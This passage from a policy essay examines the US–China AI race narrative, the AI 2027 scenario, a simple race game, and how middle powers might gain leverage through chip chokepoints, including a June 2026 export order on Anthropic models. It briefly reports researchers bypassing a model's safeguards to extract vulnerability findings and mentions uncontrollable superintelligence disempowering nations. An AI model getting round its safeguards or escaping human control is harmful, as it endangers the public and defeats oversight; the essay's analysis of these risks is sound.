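It then identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the others. Its main finding is that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to use AGI to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than it could by other means, and in some cases that might not work.

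Applying AGI to an economy or an army takes time and may require foreign customers, suppliers and bases. A country with no influence over who builds AGI first could therefore still affect how much power the builder gets from it, which weakens the case for ignoring other countries.

CNAS does not pursue that possibility in its four phases. The phases are that the United States and China are both seeking AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. The phase would stay the same if a third country acquired AGI or refused to trade with a state that had it. CNAS adds that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

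In the executive summary, other countries appear mainly in the recommendations. CNAS advises the United States to create diplomatic channels on AI with its allies as well as with China, to offer AGI products compatible with democracy, and to avoid unnecessary limits on other countries' sovereign choices. It thus treats allies as countries to consult and as potential customers. Its harder recommendations concern only China. CNAS says Washington should hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

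### The cost of a larger cast

Even writers who think other countries matter may leave them out, because a detailed story becomes much harder to write as more countries are added. If each country has two options at a turning point, two countries can produce four combinations of choices and five can produce 32. After three such turning points, there are 64 possible paths with two countries and 32,768 with five. The writer doesn't have to describe every path, but does have to explain why the story takes one and not the others. The number of relationships between pairs of countries also grows, from one with two countries to 45 with ten.

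A scenario with few actors is also easier to criticise. When AI 2027 attributes a decision to fear of a Chinese developer two months behind, readers can see the cause and dispute it. If the scenario involved a dozen governments, they might not be able to tell which one mattered. AI 2027 also invited readers to argue with the scenario and write their own alternatives, so someone who thinks Britain or India could change the outcome can show how.

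That is a reasonable defence of having few characters, but it gives no basis for choosing which ones. An engineer estimates the size of a small force before leaving it out of a calculation, and a scenario writer should likewise estimate a country's influence before leaving it out of the story. The invitation to write other branches is also limited, because a new branch inherits everything that came before it, and by mid-2027 in AI 2027 America's allies are not being kept informed. A writer who wanted Europe to matter would have to start years earlier, which means writing a different scenario.

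### Adding a country to the story

Third countries may still be able to change how a scenario ends, even though AI development is concentrated in the United States and China today. A shareholder with 2% of a company decides the vote when two others hold 49% each and disagree. A lead in building AI also does not determine who gains from it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Microsoft estimates for late 2025 in which the United States ranked 24th for the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

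A direct test would be to add a country to an existing scenario, hold the rest fixed, and see whether any major decision changes. The tester would first list the decisions that determine the ending, such as the committee's vote in AI 2027, then give the new country a stated goal and only the resources it could plausibly have by the scenario's date. AI capabilities would arrive on the same schedule, and the original characters would keep their aims and knowledge, except where the new country gave them a reason to behave differently. If every major decision stayed the same, the original writer was right to leave the country out.

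For example, suppose that in October 2027 India offered inspectors who could confirm whether DeepCent had stopped training. China might refuse to admit them, but it supports a pause in the scenario, so its consent is at least plausible. With proof that DeepCent had stopped, two of the committee members who voted to carry on might change their votes, and then the race ending would not happen as written. If Brazil only gained a large data centre for running existing models, probably no votes would change.

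Whether two members would change their minds is a matter of judgement. A lone writer who wants India to matter can always make them do so, so a tabletop exercise would be a fairer test. Several groups could play the same month with India's offer and several without it, and the organisers could compare how often the committee slowed down. They should also run some games in which the extra player has nothing useful to offer, in case adding a player makes people more cautious whatever that player says.

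Removing a country from a scenario shows only whether the plot depends on it. The plot of AI 2027 would not work without China or without Taiwan's factories, but of the two, only China makes decisions in it. Testing whether a country could change the ending requires giving its government a choice.

Testing countries one at a time could still miss a coalition. Ten governments that could not influence the committee separately might influence it together. A tester who finds that none has an effect alone should therefore test them as a group, and explain what would keep the group from splitting when Washington offered one member a better deal.

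## The case that the race is a misleading story

If India or Brazil were added to AI 2027, the United States and China would still both be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the American committee would still vote in fear of a Chinese developer two months behind. If the real Chinese government has some other aim, the scenario gets China's motive wrong, and adding more countries would not correct that.

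Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argued that the race is a misleading story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper released in May 2025. He accepts that the United States and China are rivals in AI, but rejects the stronger claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence so that it can dominate the world.

### Who says there is a race

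Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a US–China AI race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives examples. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

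A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, so the argument also depends on what China is doing. In an article for The Wire China in the second half of 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. They also wrote that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority and that state support went mainly to getting AI into use across the economy. They saw no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

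*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led AGI effort would require. That is a useful check on AI 2027, in which DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027. Outside observers could miss a secret programme, and a government can change its mind, but it would be hard to gather most of a country's AI chips under one developer without anybody noticing, especially the companies that lost them.

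Ó hÉigeartaigh also asks who gains from the story. In a passage making the same case, Amadori and colleagues point to investments, looser regulation and political influence, and add that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. A motive to exaggerate helps explain how a false story could spread, but showing that the story is false requires evidence about China.

Finally, he argues that people who believe in a race may start one, a worry he had held for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI. The paper shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.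 CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also argued that the arms-race narrative created new risks.

The 2018 paper made more cautious factual claims than its successor. It said that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh also claimed that China was not racing to AGI. This claim makes his argument stronger but easier for events to disprove.

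### Nine years of lobbying

American fears of losing to China grew after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. An article in Transformer traces how companies have used those fears since. Its author worked on the underlying research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for his view, but most of the episodes it describes involve testimony, advertisements and policy documents that anyone can check.

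| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | American firms could fall behind Chinese ones | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, which required safety tests of powerful models |
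| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | More than 30 mentions in one document | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million | Some policies would help it gain "global AI superiority" | The election of candidates who support the industry |

The first row comes from reporting by the *New Yorker*, which also found that one official came to regard Altman's claim as a sales pitch. Companies that sell to the military made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have helped increase the budget, but it might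 well have grown without them.

People have used China to argue against American AI regulation in two incompatible ways. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that companies tell policymakers China has little intention of regulating AI, so American rules would disadvantage the United States. Yet *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the chief executive of DeepMedia AI warning senators against adopting China's existing regulations. A witness could avoid contradiction by objecting only to certain Chinese rules. But together, the two arguments count against American regulation whatever China does.

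On export controls, companies disagree about what winning the race requires. At an event covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed with controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Nvidia has called the controls misguided. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was going to win the race, and then that it was "nanoseconds behind". *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Huang may have a vested interest.

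The lobbying record shows that the race is a convenient argument, but many officials seem to believe it. Amadori and colleagues cite Axios reporting that members of the Biden administration were even blunter in private than in public about beating China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a fear that China might reach AGI first. The export controls of October 2022 followed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, funded some of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping this policy. It is also Transformer's main funder, so financial interests do not divide clearly between promoters and critics of the race story.

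People still describe a race, but they no longer agree on what would count as winning it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under President Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, while his colleague David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially". On Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), which played his remarks, the host observed that the administration often uses the race to explain its push for more energy and less regulation. A rivalry over market share can be intense, but it gives a government much less reason to accept the dangers it might accept to reach superintelligence first.

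### Regulation at home and abroad

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. Washington has also pressed allies to deregulate, and Abiri argues that competition has reduced international coordination to declarations without force. If each country drops its safeguards because it expects the others to, all of them become less safe and none gains a lasting advantage.

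Abiri tests three assumptions behind the policy. The first is that a lead lasts. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how that can happen. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model quiet, but releasing the model in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic says three Chinese companies ran campaigns to do this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

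Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions in other industries. ASML's lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography and the American lead in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI needs such factories too, even if its algorithms spread quickly. A short lead could also become a long one if AI began to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the process, but a benchmark gap from 2025 is not enough to show whether they are right.

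The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation significantly. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. The comparison with AI has limits, because a two-month delay to each new model would matter little to most carmakers but would use up OpenBrain's entire lead in AI 2027.

Abiri's case is most persuasive against the third assumption, that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure. An unsafe model can harm the country that built it. It may help criminals attack computer systems or design biological weapons, and a rival may steal it. In the long term, Abiri worries that governments will deploy AGI that nobody can control. These dangers remain even if China is racing as hard as it can.

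Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the trade-off between speed and safety explicit when he ordered the military to adopt AI more quickly, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whatever companies intended when they warned about China, the race had become a stated reason to accept AI that might not do what its operators want.

### Cold wars and finish lines

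"Cold war" is a broader description of the rivalry than "race". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature that uses it. Supporters of the narrative see AI as central to national security and to an ideological contest between a dominant power and a rising one. Critics say the comparison exaggerates China's capabilities, helps technology companies and defence contractors, encourages each side to militarise, and makes it harder to cooperate on research and regulation. The paper treats the facts about China's capabilities as highly debatable, and also considers how the narrative affects national policy, companies and third countries.

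Unlike a cold war, which can continue for decades without a winner, a race ends when someone crosses a finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such line. They say the United States could permanently win a military race only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. They think politicians who promise victory should say which of these they plan to do.

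Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs disagrees with part of this in his July 2026 analysis, *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*, despite its subtitle. He rejects the assumption that every country is in the same race and argues that there are two contests. He calls the one between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". Other states, he argues, can get AI good enough for most strategic purposes without building frontier models, so they waste effort if they copy the superpowers.

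Späth also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models catch up with frontier performance within months. That fits awkwardly with his view of the superpower contest. If China can match an American model a few months later, being first is worth less, unless something irreversible happens in those months. The event usually proposed is AI rapidly improving itself, and Späth would need to show that this is likely.

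### When belief in a race starts one

A simple game shows how a story about a race could cause one. Two governments must each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risks and neither gains a lasting lead. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

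| A government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in one government's opinion, that the other will race. Its expected scores are:

Hold back: 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*

Race: 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*

Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above one third. A government that puts *p* at 20% expects 3.2 points from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. At 50% it expects 2 points from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. A rise in its estimate can therefore make a government race even if the other government's plans have not changed.

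Suppose both governments start by putting the chance at 20%. American speeches and advertisements then persuade Beijing that it is 50%. Beijing starts to race, Washington notices and does the same, and each ends up with 2 points when it could have had 4. The speeches were false when politicians gave them but had become true a year later. Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition", and Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a June 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the framing matters less for its accuracy than for its power to fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

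Some evidence suggests that American statements affect debate in China. In July 2025, a few days before a major AI conference opened in Shanghai, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the US is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. One remark cannot show how far Chinese policy has moved, but it matches the mechanism in the game quite closely.

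If a government that races alone gets 5 points instead of 3, racing has an expected score of 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than the 4 − 4*p* for not racing at every value of *p*. Both governments then race whatever they believe about each other, so the story doesn't affect their choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that appears in the title of a 2025 RAND report on the race to AGI that Rendall and colleagues cite. The threshold for racing falls from one third to zero as the lone racer's score rises from 3 to 4.

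Much of the dispute is therefore about what a lone racer would win. *Situational Awareness* says it would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", which suggests a score of 5 or more. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, accepts that a small lead could grow into such an advantage once AI automates AI research. But it adds that a superintelligence that its makers could not control might disempower both countries.

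To combine the two possibilities, suppose a lone racer gets 5 points if it controls its AI and 0 if it does not, with the other scores unchanged. If the chance of losing control is 10%, its expected score is 4.5, and it should race whatever the other side does. If the chance is 40%, its expected score is 3, and the two sides are back in the first game. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about Chinese policy and still disagree about whether race talk is dangerous, because one is more optimistic about controlling superintelligence. The outcome depends on governments' own estimates of the risk, and Rendall and colleagues fear that policymakers will dismiss the danger as science fiction. However, an official who dismisses superintelligence altogether should also doubt that there is much to gain from building it first.

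The game leaves out companies. If American developers are racing one another, Beijing may face a rapidly advancing American industry whatever Washington intends. Beijing could then reasonably put the chance of a race above one third even without any speeches about one. In that case, the story of a race would do most of its harm inside the United States, by helping to defeat laws that could slow the companies down.

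### Chinese ambitions and close capabilities

Several Chinese developers say they want to build AGI. Transformer names the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI too, though he described China's overall approach as different. CSET, replying to writers who praise China for concentrating on practical uses of AI, said that China has by no means stopped pursuing AGI.

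Ó hÉigeartaigh can answer that his claim is about the Chinese state. But he describes the American race as one between companies, and by that standard the Chinese companies seem to be in it too. They have far less money, however. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese companies can still be competitors with so little funding, but they are then weaker evidence that an entire government is trying hard to win.

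Another reply is that Chinese models are close to the best American ones. The technology analyst Dan Wang, in an essay recommended by a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China behind, though not by years. A small gap is weak evidence of China's intentions, since a company may improve its models simply to win customers, but it does affect how long China would take to join a race if its leaders changed their minds. A cautious American planner might prepare for what China could do in a year, even while agreeing that China is not trying to do it now. Limited compute would hold China back, but it would probably not give the United States many years of warning.

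The rivalry may also be real even if early accounts exaggerated it. Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a few companies and one between the superpowers. China's actions in semiconductors look like a race. Späth reports that former ASML engineers reverse-engineered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether the machine fully worked. Some have called this China's Manhattan Project. The project's aim is to make chips, so it does not show that Beijing wants to be first to superintelligence, but it would make such an attempt easier.

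The chip project also fits both sides' accounts. Those who believe in the race see it as confirmation that China was determined to catch up, while those who don't see it as a response to American export controls that a fear of Chinese AGI had helped to produce. China wanted to lead in AI long before the controls began in October 2022, so they cannot be the whole explanation, but they gave it a strong reason to make its own chips. American policy has been inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government determined to win at any cost would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. They also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

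A scenario writer could include this uncertainty by writing two branches. In one, Beijing would seek superintelligence from the start. In the other, it would concentrate on putting AI to use until American behaviour convinced it that it had to race. The committee in AI 2027 treats DeepCent's progress as a fixed danger when it votes on whether to slow down. In the second branch, the committee would also have to consider how Beijing would react to its decision.

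## The case that other countries can change the outcome

The reactions of governments other than Beijing could also matter to the committee in AI 2027. It might vote differently if the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, South Korea withheld memory chips, or India offered to inspect Chinese data centres. Much of the writing on middle powers aims more modestly to help a country do well in a future that the United States and China decide. For example, keeping access to the best American model improves a country's own prospects without changing the outcome.

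### Speed and the frontier premium

The most developed scenarios for middle powers come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, bases them on two variables. One is how fast frontier AI improves. The other, which the paper calls the "frontier premium", is how much better the leading systems are than open models and other low-cost options. The result is a two-by-two matrix:

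| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

Chokepoint World is the closest to AI 2027. One company or a small group builds advanced AI that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and developers learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips, and China falls further behind. As the models' military uses grow, Washington has more reason to restrict access to them. Countries without access lose most. The Carnegie paper advises countries to find, if they can, a place in the supply chain or another form of interdependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

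The names of the other three worlds indicate their places in the matrix, and other writers' work helps to describe them. Transform or Die could arise if AI improved quickly but developers failed to protect their methods, so that open-weight models kept up. Most countries could then get good models. Those that reorganised their companies, schools and public services fastest would gain the most, while countries where people lost their jobs before institutions adapted would lose out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* recommends a strategy suited to this world. It urges middle powers to stop trying to win a race to build frontier AI and to use their functioning economies and bureaucracies to adapt it well.

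But attackers would have the same models. Leicht points out in AI Frontiers that if misuse became harmful enough, even China might have to release fewer models openly. The premium would then grow again.

Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large premium, which gives Washington time to decide who may use which model. It resembles what Leicht calls a "securitized world", where each power shares its best models only with trusted partners. To qualify, a country must be hard to replace and show that it can guard model weights and enforce export controls. Close allies and important suppliers gain, while everyone else has to use older models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes alignment with one superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing to provide access over the long term. It advises countries that make this bet to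 put the terms in writing, including when the superpower may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to change course.

In Adopt for Advantage, AI is more like an ordinary industrial technology. Several suppliers sell similar models, and countries gain by using them in industries where they already have skills and data. A government could hedge, as Chatham House calls it, by buying from several countries, requiring the products to work together, and building its own only where dependence would be dangerous. Chatham House thinks hedging suits Japan and Singapore, but warns that it takes a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious. Countries with little compute might do best in this world, which overlaps with the worlds CFG left out of its scenarios.

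Since no government knows which world it will get, Winter-Levy and his co-authors look for strategies that work in several. They conclude that leverage from a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every world they consider. They acknowledge that their variables are connected, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute may both be fast and favour the leading country.

Both variables in the matrix depend on the supply of chips, which the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help to determine. If these countries limited the supply, progress would probably slow, and the American lead might shrink. Together they might therefore be able to affect which of the four worlds comes about, although the matrix treats both variables as conditions to which middle powers must adapt.

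### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the premium are usually given in months. In his July 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Leicht put leading open developers such as DeepSeek roughly half a year behind the frontier. He thought China might find it harder to catch up in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because American developers led that work and China was short of compute. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a lag of five to twelve months on benchmarks. In September 2026, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

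The size of the premium also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models, and it would probably grow if they stopped. A middle power that uses open models to reduce its dependence on Washington therefore also depends on decisions made in China.

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. Suppose the best model's score on some test rises by 12 points a year. An open model six months behind will score 6 points lower. If progress becomes four times as fast and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 24 points. Faster progress could turn Transform or Die into Chokepoint World even if open models fell no further behind in time.

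Comparisons between public models also leave out models that companies have not released. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal research, so a country could have an open model close to the best public one and still be far behind OpenBrain.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Shortly before, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos.

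On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

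The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases.

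On 26 June the US government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI introduced its new model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, in a limited preview (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Trump administration had asked for the staggered release and that customers needed government clearance first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

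For 19 days, a decision in Washington denied American allies a model they had only just received. The damage to most users was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available. The order also hurt the United States, since American customers lost access too. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, which would let the United States carry out the threat with less harm to itself.

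Anthropic attributes the end of the controls to its work with the US government and other companies, and does not mention pressure from foreign governments. Its international partners also waited longer than the first American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. The allies therefore count as reacting under the coding rule used for the scenarios.

Conjecture, a London AI company, was pessimistic about this kind of dependence in its 2025 modelling of AI geopolitics. The model assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and focuses on rapid progress with large military benefits. In that case, a middle power is secure only if a superpower wins the race without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the sovereignty of countries it could easily overpower. If each of these had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the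 chance of all three would be about 34%.

Conjecture argues that middle powers cannot compete in the race or deter it through unilateral pressure. This leaves open whether several of them could deter it together.

### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A country that controls an essential part of the AI supply chain can credibly threaten to withhold it only if the target cannot quickly replace it and the country can endure an embargo for longer than the target can. If several countries make the part, they also have to agree to withhold it.

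The first two conditions can be written as a simple rule. Let *s* be the number of months that the target's stock of the part will last, and *b* the number of months of shortage it could bear after that. Let *r* be the number of months it needs to develop a substitute, and *h* the number of months the holder can keep up the embargo. The threat works only if:

*r* > *s* + *b* and *h* > *s* + *b*

For example, a target that has six months of stock and could bear four months of shortage can hold out for ten months. If a substitute would take three years and the holder could keep up the embargo for a year, the target should give in, preferably before the embargo begins. The target can wait if retaliation would force the holder to stop after three months, or if a substitute would be ready in eight months.

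ASML's machines do very well on *r*, since nobody else sells them, but they also give the target a large *s*, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had for as long as they could maintain them. An embargo on new machines would therefore limit the growth of compute over several years but do little to a training run planned for next month. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would have a faster effect, as would withholding fast memory, which every new AI processor needs.

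Countries would have less time to use chokepoints in some of Carnegie's worlds than in others. Winter-Levy and his colleagues say that chokepoints are most valuable in scenarios where AI threatens middle powers most. But if the threat comes from rapid progress, a slow embargo might take effect only after the important decisions had been made. To influence the October 2027 vote in AI 2027, the Netherlands would probably have had to threaten an embargo on new machines in 2026, when few people thought a vote was coming. Taiwan could have waited longer because its factories were still making most of America's AI chips.

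Whether supplier countries need to agree on an embargo depends on whether they make the same product. Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories are needed at different stages of chip production, so either country could interrupt it without the other, though it would then face the retaliation alone. In fast memory, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix compete with the American company Micron. Micron could not replace all of their output at once, but it would gain customers from any Korean embargo.

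Washington has many ways to retaliate. Brookings lists conditions on the sale of AI chips, tighter rules for cloud customers, trade measures on semiconductors, and pressure through security relationships. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington can use those rules to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling such equipment to a third country, but not to force it to sell to an American factory.

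For many allies, security would be the hardest of these to do without. South Korea might cope without Nvidia's latest chips for a year, but not without American military protection. Its *h* in a dispute with the United States could therefore be very small, however dominant its memory companies are.

### Using leverage without an embargo

Brookings draws a different conclusion from the same supply chains. American technology depends on lithography systems, memory, wafers and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but Brookings says that these suppliers should not treat their positions "as instruments of pressure", because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It argues that mutual dependence should instead give everyone a reason for restraint. The two views differ partly in presentation, since dependence gives Washington a reason for restraint only if it thinks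 its allies might withhold something.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other places where it matters who operates a system and under which country's law. Governments would commit to buying from one another, which would give the new suppliers revenue.

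Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. It also describes Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission.

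Countries that belong to American initiatives may find it harder to pursue independent projects. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling signatories that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

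Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* puts more emphasis on bargaining, and argues that the most promising source of leverage is a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects. A country would choose such a sector and build its economic and foreign policy around it. The bottleneck need not be in chips, since a country with excellent factories or rare industrial data might control something AI companies need before their models can earn money. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly expects most of the inputs that complement AI to be outside the United States, so other countries could receive a large share of the economic gains if they kept their access to frontier models.

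To protect that access, Forethought suggests that countries host secure data centres in return for guarantees, use frontier AI so widely that cutting them off would cost the AI companies a lot of business, and buy shares in those companies. These measures would give American companies a reason to lobby on behalf of foreign customers. They would have been less useful on 12 June, when Anthropic disagreed with the government's order but obeyed it within hours.

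Leicht argues that staying neutral is harder than it looks. Neutrality works best in what he calls a mercantilist world, where both powers want to sell as much AI as possible and a country can buy from each. The worst case for a neutral country is that the United States restricts its best models while China offers cheaper ones without restrictions. The country might then choose the Chinese models to save money and later find that it needed the American ones for its security.

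In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht also suggests that middle powers could upset the expected two-power order by mistake. He thinks their governments are damaging their own positions because they do not understand how fast AI is advancing. Scenario writers rarely consider such mistakes, but a government that misjudges a crisis may affect other countries as much as one that handles it well.

Tran considers how "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical ability and enough political freedom to work with both sides, could gain influence without withholding anything. Advanced AI systems are opaque even to their developers, and neither superpower can easily verify the other's systems or promises. She argues that this creates a role for countries whose audits, certificates and standards both sides trust.

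She studies three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. After the American chip controls of 2022, it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore chooses partners issue by issue and makes its rules compatible with several systems. India tries to change what the negotiations are about, as when it moved the 2023 G20 summit towards development and inclusion.

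The Korean case is the strongest because Washington made an identifiable concession by granting waivers, though in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. It is harder to tell whether Singapore's standards or India's language changed any government's behaviour. Tran does not claim to have a full causal theory, or that the three countries planned these strategies in advance.

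Her theory does give a reason to take the earlier example of India offering inspectors in October 2027 seriously. An offer to verify a pause does no harm to the United States and invites less retaliation than an embargo. But the inspectors would need access to the most secret data centres in both countries, and a reputation for fair audits of commercial software might not be enough to get it.

### Splits, substitutes and single-use threats

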